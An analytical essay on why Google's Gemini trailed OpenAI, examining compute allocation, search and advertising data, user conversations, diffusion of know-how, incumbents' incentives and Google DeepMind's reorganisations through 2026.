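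A firm that doesn't already have the chips must wait far longer. In October 2026, Pichai told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Google's current supply of compute reflected choices he had made in 2024, and that the company plans two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). On that timescale, money that Google committed to new data centres in 2023 would mostly have become usable compute in 2025 or 2026, so in a race lasting months, its cash mattered less than the chips it already had.

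### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

If building a leading model took mostly compute, other companies with plenty of it should also have caught up, and companies with little should have stayed behind. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table allows a rough check of this.

| Model | Company | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
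| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

Epoch is confident in its estimate of Llama 3.1's compute because the developer published the details. It labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and either could be far from the true value.

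Meta is the closest parallel to Google because it is also an established firm with a huge advertising business and its own research laboratory. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball expected Meta to have the world's second-largest stock of H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and noted that it used this stock to attract researchers. In July 2024 the spending seemed to be helping, as Llama 3.1 scored one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading model. Nine months later, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a level OpenAI had passed about seven months earlier.

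Maverick used about a seventeenth of the compute of Llama 3.1, so it does not show that a huge training run can fail. Meta had the chips but did not release a model that made full use of them. Its case is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that a company with enough compute will use it than against the scaling formula. Meta also remained competitive afterward. Its Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April 2026, less than four months after a rival first reached that level.

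xAI is the best evidence for the power of money. Musk founded it in 2023, and it had no search index, no old research laboratory and no installed fleet of chips. Between Grok 2 in August 2024 and Grok 3 six months later, xAI raised its training compute almost twelvefold. Grok 4, in July 2025, matched the score of OpenAI's o3, which had come out 12 weeks before. A company can evidently buy its way close to the frontier, but this one took about two years, and the price was high. GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 and scored three points more on less than a seventh of the compute, if Epoch's estimates are near the truth. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap, so GPT-5 may not have been better. It is much harder to explain away a sevenfold difference in compute that bought no visible advantage.

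OpenAI's own models also show that more compute does not guarantee a higher score, and comparing them avoids differences between companies. GPT-4.5 was the largest model in the GPT series. GPT-5 followed less than six months later, used about 17% as much compute, and scored 12 points higher on the ECI. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 could use the reasoning methods that OpenAI had introduced in September 2024, and these improved results on the ECI's tests more than size did.

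DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, is an example of how far a follower can get with less compute. Its V4 Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5 eight and a half months later, using about 15% of the compute. It also scored 24 points more than GPT-4 with less than half the compute, which gives an idea of how much methods had improved in three years. A follower gets much of that improvement with less effort because it knows what is possible and can read what others publish. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 161.3, which put V4 Pro about ten months behind at the usual rate of progress.

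The scaling formula is consistent with these comparisons because it describes what happens when a laboratory keeps its method and spends more. Different laboratories use different methods, and in 2025 those differences were large enough to obscure the effect of a sevenfold gap in compute. A company must spend a certain amount to compete for first place, but among companies above that level, compute has been a poor guide to which has the most capable models.

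### Who gets Google's chips

Gemini also never had all of Google's compute available to it. Google's chips run Search, YouTube and the Gemini app, and Google Cloud rents them to other companies. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half, or just over half, of the company's machine-learning compute that year would go to Cloud (Alphabet, 2026). Gemini research had to share the rest with Google's other products.

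Dividing chips among several uses can greatly reduce an incumbent's advantage in research. Suppose it owns five times as many chips as its rival, assigns half to cloud customers and needs half of the remainder for its own products. That leaves 1.25 times the rival's total for research. The rival must serve its users too, so the true advantage would be somewhat bigger, but still far less than fivefold. A firm can easily move some chips between internal uses, as Ashkenazi said Google can with its TPUs, but it is harder to take back chips promised to a customer.

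Ashkenazi told the conference that Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand from customers than it could supply. In the second quarter of 2026, Cloud revenue was 82% higher than a year before, which Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) attributed to demand for AI infrastructure and AI products. When analysts on the same call asked him why the next Gemini model was late, he replied that Google was still at the frontier in many respects but needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). Google's infrastructure business was booming while its model fell behind, which suggests that the success of the infrastructure is a poor measure of the model.

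Some of the chips went to Gemini's direct competitors. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimated that Google was selling Anthropic more than 20% of all the TPUs it would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. Anthropic already rented hundreds of thousands more, and Google had promised further rentals to Anthropic and Meta. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has called such sales the natural result of being a "platform company". Kan and colleagues estimated Gemini's annualized revenue at $12 billion and expected TPU sales to bring in about $120 billion by the end of 2027.

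Kan and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, blamed "poor compute allocation" for part of Gemini's trouble. They contrasted Google with Meta and SpaceX (now xAI's owner), which rent out spare capacity on terms that let them reclaim it for their own researchers. Their figures come from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, and their verdict on Gemini proved too harsh over the following months. Three years earlier, SemiAnalysis had called Google the most compute-rich company in the world and concluded that Gemini would easily beat GPT-4. Google had not run short of chips since then, but the analysts had started to look at who was using them.

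Pichai disputes that Cloud comes first. According to EconoTimes, he told Kantrowitz in the October interview that DeepMind's frontier research gets first priority for Google's compute, and that Google gives up short-term Cloud revenue as a result. He did not say how much compute the researchers get or how much revenue Google loses. Both accounts could be true. Google may put its researchers first each time it plans new capacity, yet have promised customers so much, years in advance, that it cannot quickly give the researchers more when a model runs late.

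Google could in principle avoid the choice by building enough capacity for everyone, and it is trying. Alphabet's capital spending was just over $50 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. About 60% of the 2025 spending on technical infrastructure went on chips, and the rest went on data centres and networks. In March 2026 the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and it later raised that figure. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That was 21% more than the cash its operations brought in, and the company sold stock and took on debt. The $118 billion in cash that made Google look unbeatable in 2023 would have paid for a little over two quarters of spending at that rate.

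## Search index, advertising data and user data

According to the scaling formula, a firm that uses five times as much compute for a training run also needs more than twice as much text. Optimists in 2023 thought Google had enough, but outsiders could only guess how useful its search index, search logs, videos and advertising data were for building a chatbot.

Much more became known in 2025, when executives from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had to testify about which data their companies used and which they wanted. A US judge, Amit Mehta, had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he held a second trial to decide on remedies. The testimony covered AI because the Justice Department wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance there. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Mehta issued on 2 September, sets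 out much of this evidence.

Data can help a developer during pre-training, during post-training, or when a finished model looks something up before answering. The kinds of data Google holds differ greatly in which of these they help with and in how freely Google may use them.

### Web pages, books and video

Pre-training requires enormous amounts of long, varied text. Google's technical report *Gemini* lists web documents, books and code among the training data for the first Gemini models, along with images, audio and video, but it doesn't name specific sources or give a total. According to testimony, Google pre-trains Gemini on a dataset called the Google Common Corpus, which comes from a store of public web pages that its search crawler has visited in the last few months.

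Any laboratory can get web pages, though, because the non-profit Common Crawl publishes copies for anyone to download. An internal Google document described Common Crawl as much smaller than Google's own store, with a little over 3 billion documents in its latest release. The court blacked out Google's figure, but according to another exhibit, Google reduces a trillion links to the 100 billion it processes for possible indexing.

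If an average page holds about 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, one release of Common Crawl contains about 3 trillion tokens and Google's 100 billion pages contain about 100 trillion. The formula's best model needs 8 to 17 trillion tokens at GPT-4's compute and 17 to 40 trillion at five times that compute. By this estimate, Google had enough text for the training run SemiAnalysis forecast, at least before filtering, but a rival with only one release of Common Crawl did not.

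But rivals can combine many releases, run their own crawlers and buy licences. Meta's Llama models are a good test, because the court found that Meta trains them on data from open sources. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dividing the compute by six times the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta found that much text without owning a search engine, and the model came within a point of the leader on the Epoch index in July 2024. Google's larger store would become a real advantage only if its competitors ran out of good text, and there is little sign that such a shortage decided the competition in 2023 or 2024.

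Page counts also exaggerate Google's advantage because most pages are of little use for training. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the government, described one training corpus whose makers had kept only 0.14% of the open data they started with. A small amount of the right text can have a large effect. Google's researchers gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on extracts from websites related to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. Its score rose to 96.0%, compared with the 92.3% they measured for GPT-4 in the same setting. Google presented this result as a warning that such benchmarks can easily mislead.

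In pre-training, the search index may help most with choosing text. Google already scores pages for spam and measures how many important pages link to them, and these scores could help it pick pages worth training on. In a comment on a briefing document, Demis Hassabis suggested training a model on search data, including rankings, and comparing it with a model trained without that data. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told the court he wasn't aware that Google had ever built such a model, according to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

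Google may not use everything it has crawled, either. It lets publishers opt out of having their pages used to train its AI, and Collins was questioned about an August 2024 document in which these opt-outs had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. The document probably described one dataset rather than all of Gemini's training text, because 160 billion tokens is at most about 2% of what a model on GPT-4's scale would need. Collins also confirmed that the opt-out applied only to Google DeepMind. The search division could further train a Gemini model on the excluded pages for use in search, including the AI summaries above search results.

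Publishers are in a weak position to object because a site that blocks Google's crawler risks losing visitors from Google. In January 2026, a Google executive told a House of Lords committee that publishers could opt out of AI training without being penalised in search. She also said that Google should not have to pay to train on freely available pages (Tobitt, 2026, *Google IP boss*). Some sites admit Google's crawler while blocking others, but Mehta found little evidence of how common this is.

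Google also has a huge collection of scanned library books, which offer long, edited text that the open web often lacks. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could copy books to make them searchable and show short extracts. The ruling did not settle whether a company may train a language model on those books. Google's report on Gemini mentions books without saying whether they came from this collection, so outsiders cannot tell how much the collection contributed.

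OpenAI reportedly used even YouTube, which looks like the clearest case of data that only Google can use because its rules forbid using its videos for applications "independent" of the site. The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (2024) reported that an OpenAI team had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition tool, and used the text to train GPT-4. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped collect the videos. The team went ahead despite objections from employees who thought this broke YouTube's rules. Google also transcribed YouTube videos for its own models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, and Meta Stole Content at Scale to Train AI*.

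At 150 words a minute, transcripts of a million hours of speech come to 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the text the formula gives for a model of GPT-4's size. The transcripts may have been more useful per token than other text, since people talk differently from how they write, but they cannot have been a large part of the training data. YouTube's pictures and sound are probably more useful to Google, because it trained Gemini on images, audio and video together with text from the start.

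### Looking things up

A trained model contains no information about events after its developer collected the training data, and retraining takes weeks or months. Developers provide newer information by letting the model use a search engine, a technique called grounding. The chatbot turns the user's message into a search query and adds text from the results to the model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. Grounding also reduces invented facts but does not eliminate them.

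Google's index is best suited to this job. The Gemini app uses a tool called FastSearch, which returns a short ranked list of results faster than ordinary Google Search, though the results are somewhat lower in quality. Google's cloud customers can also ground their models on Google results, but they receive only information from the results, not the ranked list. Google's Knowledge Graph is a database of five billion people, places and things, and the app can use parts of it that outside customers cannot.

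Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had approached Google for search access in July 2024 after having trouble with its existing search provider, which he did not name. ChatGPT used technology from Microsoft's Bing. Google declined in August, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025). Google did agree to supply search results to Meta.

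Michigan Public (2025) reported from the trial that OpenAI had meanwhile begun building its own index. Witnesses said that a company with enough money could fairly soon build an index that answered 80% of queries, but that the last 20% are rare queries that often depend on obscure pages a new search engine may not have discovered. In testimony that the US Department of Justice later used as an exhibit, Turley said that OpenAI had not yet reached 80% and that slightly more than half of what people wanted from ChatGPT relied on such rare queries. He told the court that a good index would take several years to build, and that Google's data would speed this up.

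Turley had a reason to stress how much OpenAI needed the data, because the company stood to gain from the order he supported. Eddy Cue of Apple made a similar point, although Apple receives large payments from Google. He thought AI companies already had excellent language models and that only their smaller search indexes kept them from challenging Google for the default position in Apple's browser.

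Still, Google's search index had not given its models a visible lead by 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that they had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or other technical benchmarks. Durrett argued that a better index should lead to better grounded answers, but declined to say that Google's AI products were superior. A chatbot also doesn't need an index for some current facts. Collins gave the example of sports scores, which an AI company can buy from a supplier.

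A search index is therefore an advantage in building a product people rely on for news, local information and obscure facts. It does much less to raise a model's score on mathematics or programming tests. Gupta, the investor who expected Google to win because of its record of trusted sources, had a better argument about chatbots than about the models behind them.

### Searches and clicks

In addition to its index of the web, Google keeps logs of how people use its search engine. One of its systems, Glue, stores the text of each query, the user's location and type of device, the results on the page, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long they stayed. Part of Glue, called Navboost, draws on 13 months of this data. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

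Google uses these logs to rank web pages, but it does not pre-train Gemini on them. Collins testified that Google had considered doing so and concluded that the benefits were not worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data to train base models either. The logs would probably add little to pre-training, because a typical query is a few words long and a click records only which page someone preferred. The pages that explain the subject are already in the crawl.

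The logs have more obvious uses after pre-training. Google's search team trains a version of Gemini on "Search data" to write its AI summaries, although the trial did not establish what kind of data this was or how much it helped. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, suggested that logs could also help a chatbot write its own search queries. He said that Microsoft's Copilot might not be able to write a suitable query for good local pizza restaurants because Bing had received too few queries of that kind.

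Even in search, a huge search log has become less essential. Google trained its RankEmbed ranking system on one-hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, and got better results. RankEmbed uses the meaning of a query as well as its exact words. It helped most with rare queries, where a bigger log should have mattered most.

### Advertising profiles and private messages

On the All-In podcast, the speaker who expected Google to beat GPT-4 within six months cited its advertising network as one of the reasons. Google's advertising data includes which advertisements people saw and clicked, and advertisers add information about purchases, time spent on their sites, loyalty schemes and visits to shops. Google uses this data to estimate how likely someone is to click an advertisement and to decide which one to show.

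In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, which is a different problem from predicting clicks. An advertising record might show that somebody in Leeds searched for running shoes, saw four advertisements and clicked the third. It contains almost no language and nothing about how shoes are made, why knees hurt or how to write a program that sorts shoes by price. A billion such records would barely improve a model's predictions of ordinary text, though they would help it predict clicks, which Google's advertising systems already do well.

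Advertising data could be more useful for personalized answers. If a user asks which sofa to buy, a program could add to the model's input that they have two small children and recently moved to a flat. This would make the answer more relevant without making the model more capable, and no general benchmark would show the difference.

Google could also use purchases to train a model, rewarding it for recommendations that led to a sale and were not followed by a return. But the model might learn to sell things rather than give good advice. People were not yet using chatbots much for shopping in early 2025, and the Gemini app carried no advertisements. To answer shopping questions, a chatbot has to know what is for sale and at what price, which an advertising profile does not include. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the app, testified that a chatbot would probably need a search index or retailers'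 databases to answer such questions.

Contracts also limit how Google can use advertisers' data. Advertisers regard their sales data as particularly sensitive, and Google promises in its terms not to share it without their consent. A language model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data, so one trained on a retailer's sales figures might reveal them to a competitor.

Email and private documents carry a more serious form of the same risk. Unlike advertising records, they contain plenty of natural language, so in principle they would be good pre-training material. But a model that repeated somebody's medical correspondence to a stranger would be a disaster for Google, and the company has said that it does not train Gemini on the content of Gmail messages. Private mail is more useful when an assistant searches a user's own messages with permission, for instance to find a flight time.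 That gives Google a way to attract people who already keep their mail and documents with it, but it could not have helped Gemini match GPT-4.

### What Google must share

Mehta's ruling gave competitors access to some of this data, and his reasons are relevant to the optimists' premise. He refused to make Google share the data it used to train Gemini because the government had not shown that Google's advantage in search data made its AI answers better than its competitors'. He thought the evidence suggested that it did not. He also refused to make Google share advertising data or the Knowledge Graph.

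He did order Google to give qualified competitors a single snapshot of information about its index. For each page, the snapshot lists an identifier, the address, duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and whether the page suits mobile devices. It does not include the pages themselves or Google's quality and popularity scores, so a competitor would have the addresses but would still have to crawl the web. Google must also share the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, with privacy protections, and sell search results to competitors while they develop their own search engines.

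The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, criticised Mehta for cutting back the government's proposals so far that sharing both index and click data might be ineffective. Privacy protection could further reduce the value of the click data. An expert at the trial pointed out that when Google had to release search data under European law, its privacy filters removed 99% of the queries. Competitors most need rare queries, which are also the most likely to identify a person.

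The final judgment came in December 2025 and applies for six years. Most of it was to take effect 180 days later, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend the data sharing during Google's appeal, because it was still months away and its possible harm was not yet clear, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again. By October, Google was asking the appeals court to throw out the whole monopoly verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government has also appealed, and both sides requested a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The order came too late to affect the race of 2023 to 2025, whatever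 the appeals court decides.

### OpenAI's conversations

OpenAI had data that Google lacked. ChatGPT's users had held hundreds of millions of conversations before Google opened Bard to the public. While a search log might contain the words "python csv error", a conversation about the same problem might contain the program, the error message, the chatbot's suggestion and the user's complaint that it did not work. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on business customers' chats.

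Such records are most useful for post-training. They show a developer where the model fails and what people ask for, which is hard to guess in advance. A user who gives a thumbs-down or asks for another answer provides a rough version of the rankings that OpenAI had been paying trainers to produce. Users also try to make a chatbot misbehave in ways its developers did not anticipate. Google had let people in the US sign up to try LaMDA in a test app from August 2022 and had collected their feedback. But by the time it announced Bard in February 2023, it had probably learned much less this way than OpenAI had from ChatGPT.

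ChatGPT received far more queries than the Gemini app for years. Google estimated that on 28 March 2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 1.2 billion queries a day, nearly nine times the Gemini app's 140 million. Google presented these figures in a court case in which it benefited from appearing to be behind, but OpenAI's own estimate for December 2024 showed a similarly wide gap, with 85% of the US market for itself and 7% for Gemini.

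Yet Google reached the top of the Epoch index with Gemini 2.5 Pro within days of that March estimate. Meta AI was then handling over 200 million queries a day, more than Gemini, but the Llama 4 model that Meta released in April was 12 points behind. Anthropic is an even better counterexample because its chatbot, Claude, had only 3% of the US market in December 2024, by OpenAI's estimate, yet Anthropic had the highest rating on Arena by March 2026. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so having more conversations to learn from should help a company more there than on other rankings.

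The most likely explanation is that a developer soon has as many conversations as it can use. Even 140 million queries a day comes to about 50 billion a year, far more than any team could read or rate. Developers can also pay experts to write and judge examples, which gives them better data on difficult subjects than most users provide. Conversations became even less important after September 2024, when reasoning models took the top places in the rankings. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises, and they can produce many such problems without any users.

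OpenAI's head start in collecting user conversations probably mattered most in 2023, when Google did not yet know how the public would use a chatbot. By early 2025 it no longer kept Google from building a better model. It may still help OpenAI keep its customers, since people find it harder to leave a chatbot that remembers two years of their questions.

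## Know-how, staff and company organisation

To catch up with OpenAI, Google needed talented researchers, and few people doubted that it had them. It also had to learn what OpenAI had worked out on its own, and then act on it. The optimists of 2023 assumed that Google had the researchers it needed and could turn their work into a leading model within months.

### How a leader's knowledge reaches its followers

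The easiest way to learn from a competitor is to read its papers. OpenAI got the transformer from a Google paper, and in March 2023 the chip company Cerebras trained a family of models using the ratio of training text to model size that DeepMind had published a year earlier. But OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Papers also tend to leave out failed attempts, which a follower may then repeat.

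Researchers also know what failed, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined Google in 2000 and worked early on to improve its search engine's spelling correction, according to Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called him the person most responsible for the current AI revolution. Shazeer also helped invent mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, so a model can have more parameters without more computation per token.

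Shazeer left Google in 2021 to run the chatbot start-up Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for his return, key members of his team and the start-up's technology, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*. He became one of the leaders of Gemini, but left for OpenAI in June 2026, about two years after his return.

A follower can also train on a rival's outputs, a technique known as distillation. The follower sends a stronger model thousands of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. In March 2023, researchers from several universities partly used this method to build a chatbot called Vicuna. They trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a public website, which got around OpenAI's restrictions on its own service, and the training cost $300. Distillation can quickly copy a style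 of answering and some skills, but it is less useful to a company that wants to lead, because the new model mostly learns what the stronger model can already do.

Finally, a follower benefits from knowing that something works. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas, only one of them is any good, and testing each takes two months. If the lab tries them in random order, it will need five and a half tests on average, or 11 months. A competitor that can see which idea succeeded needs two months. Something like this may have happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Epoch index about a month later. Both companies had probably started work on such models before September, so OpenAI's example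 can explain only part of their speed.

### The "no moat" memo

A memo leaked from Google in May 2023 argued that knowledge was spreading so fast that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep a lead. Its author thought both companies would lose to open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The "moat" in the memo's title is business slang for a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it, as did other researchers they consulted.

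Meta had started this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model it shared only with researchers. Somebody leaked the parameters within about a week. By mid-March, amateurs could adapt LLaMA in a few hours on a single graphics card, thanks to a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

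W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B can have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A can have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. The memo says the reduction can reach a factor of several thousand. Corrections can also be added together, so one person could teach a model to follow instructions and another could then add dialogue.

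The memo concluded that many people making cheap improvements to small models would overtake companies that spent months training giant ones. One example was Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train. More than half the time, people preferred its answer to ChatGPT's or had no preference. The memo predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. It also called secrecy pointless, because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and "we can assume they know everything we know". It recommended that Google publish the parameters of some small models and profit from what others built on them, as it had with its Chrome browser and Android phone software.

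The $100 covered only the last step of Koala's training. Meta had already paid for the pre-training, which gave Koala most of its knowledge. Casual conversation is also an easy test, and a model that does well at it may still fail at hard programming problems.

Three years later, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4.

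The memo was therefore right that a lead in know-how does not last long, but open models had still not overtaken closed ones. The memo also did not predict which companies would keep the gap small. The best open models of 2026 come from companies that can afford to train large models from scratch, which the memo called "the hard path". Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Customers also kept paying for closed models. Google took some of the memo's advice and now publishes the parameters of Gemma, a family of smaller models. People had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

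The four-month lag of open models is a useful benchmark for Google, because most of their developers have far fewer chips and no better access to OpenAI's secrets. Know-how spread more slowly at first. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 16 months after GPT-4 and scored three points higher. A lack of know-how could therefore have delayed Google by many months in 2023, but by 2026 it was a poor explanation for a long delay.

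### Why an incumbent may hold back

A company may know how to build a product and still have good reason not to sell it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described what economists now call the replacement effect. A newcomer with a new product gains all the profit it makes. An incumbent gains only the difference between that profit and the profit the new product displaces:

incumbent's gain = profit from the new product − profit lost on the old one

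To write a 400-token answer, a chatbot with 100 billion parameters does about 80 trillion calculations, at two per parameter for each token. A search engine does much of its work in advance, when it builds the index, and reuses that work for all later searches. A chatbot's answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results.

In an invented example, 1,000 searches bring in $50 from advertising and cost $10 to answer, for a profit of $40. A chatbot answering the same 1,000 questions would bring in $40 and cost $20, for a profit of $20.

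| Who decides | Profit without a chatbot | Profit with a chatbot | Gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Google, while no rival has a chatbot | $40 | $20 | −$20 |
| Google, after a rival's chatbot has taken these questions | $0 | $20 | $20 |

The chatbot is profitable, so a newcomer should launch it, but Google should not as long as nobody else does. If a tenth of Google's $160 billion in search revenue moved to the chatbot, Google would lose $12.8 billion in search profit and gain $6.4 billion in chatbot profit. The loss shrinks if people also ask the chatbot questions they would never have typed into a search engine. With these numbers, Google breaks even when half of the chatbot's questions are new.

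In the last row of the table, a rival has already taken those searches, so Google has nothing left to protect by waiting and gains as much as the newcomer. The row overstates this gain, because it is calculated as if Google would win back every question. If Google won back half, it would still gain $10. An incumbent can therefore be slow for years and then speed up without any change in its skills.

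Dias (2026) argues in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google* that Google's incentives may still lead it to protect its search engine rather than disrupt it. He compares Google to Microsoft, which also had the data, chips and distribution to win.

### LaMDA

Google's chatbot LaMDA is a good test of this theory. Google announced it in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and until then let the public try it only in a small test app. Within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA. Google already had a chatbot, so a scientific breakthrough in those ten weeks can't explain the announcement. The main change was that a competitor now had one too, which is when the replacement effect predicts that an incumbent will act.

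Fear of embarrassment or harm would also explain the timing. LaMDA, like all such models, sometimes gave false answers, and these would have looked worse coming from Google than from a little-known start-up. After millions of people had tried ChatGPT and put up with its mistakes, Google had less to fear. Zoubin Ghahramani was referring to harm when he said that an uncontrolled release would not be responsible. He said this before ChatGPT came out, so he was not making excuses for having lost.

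There is some thin direct evidence for the commercial motive. Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but was not allowed to release it, for fear of disrupting Google's core business. They did not name the chatbot, and their claim seems to rest on a social media post by a former Google employee who now works at OpenAI. Safety and commercial concerns probably both played a part. Those worried about safety and those worried about advertising revenue both wanted to hold the chatbot back, so nobody at Google had to decide which worry mattered more.

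The fear of losing search revenue may also have been exaggerated. In August 2026, Pichai was still telling staff about "incredible momentum" in Search, even though nearly a billion people a month were using Google's Gemini app by then.

### Merging Brain and DeepMind

The April 2023 merger was supposed to make Google faster. Hassabis later said one practical reason for it was that Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects (Fortune, 2026). By the corrected scaling formula, a model trained with half the compute has about 13% more reducible error, so two rival teams splitting Google's chips equally would each have started at a disadvantage.

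The two labs had merged, but their researchers stayed on separate continents. This complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* reported insiders' claims that the merger had not gone smoothly and that Hassabis disliked the new focus on commercial products. He had reportedly considered leaving even before the merger.

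The merger was also incomplete. Google Research still had teams building models until April 2024, when Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that all this work would move to Google DeepMind. He wanted to put the most compute-intensive model building in one place and give product teams a single point of contact. For 18 months after the merger, the Gemini chatbot stayed in the division that ran search and advertising, the part of the company with the most to lose from a chatbot. In October 2024, Google's *The AI opportunity* announced that the chatbot's team would also join DeepMind. The Information called the original arrangement a mistake that had limited Google's ability to compete with OpenAI.

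Google reached the top of the Epoch index five months after the chatbot team moved, so finishing the merger may have helped. But Shazeer had also returned in 2024, and Google had learned how to train reasoning models. Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

### The changes of August 2026

In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's first chief AI architect. He reported directly to Pichai in this role, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). His job was to build Gemini into Google's products. He moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and gradually became the central figure in Gemini's development. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) drew on interviews with seven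 people who knew the project, two of whom said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after getting it started in 2023.

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind without the title of chief executive, and now oversees Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day.

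Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years, together with Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him from the start. Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, two of Google's most senior engineers, went with them. Their new company, Discovery Loop, aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google is a founding investor and will sell it cloud computing. Shazeer was already at OpenAI, so Kavukcuoglu was the only one of Gemini's leaders still at Google.

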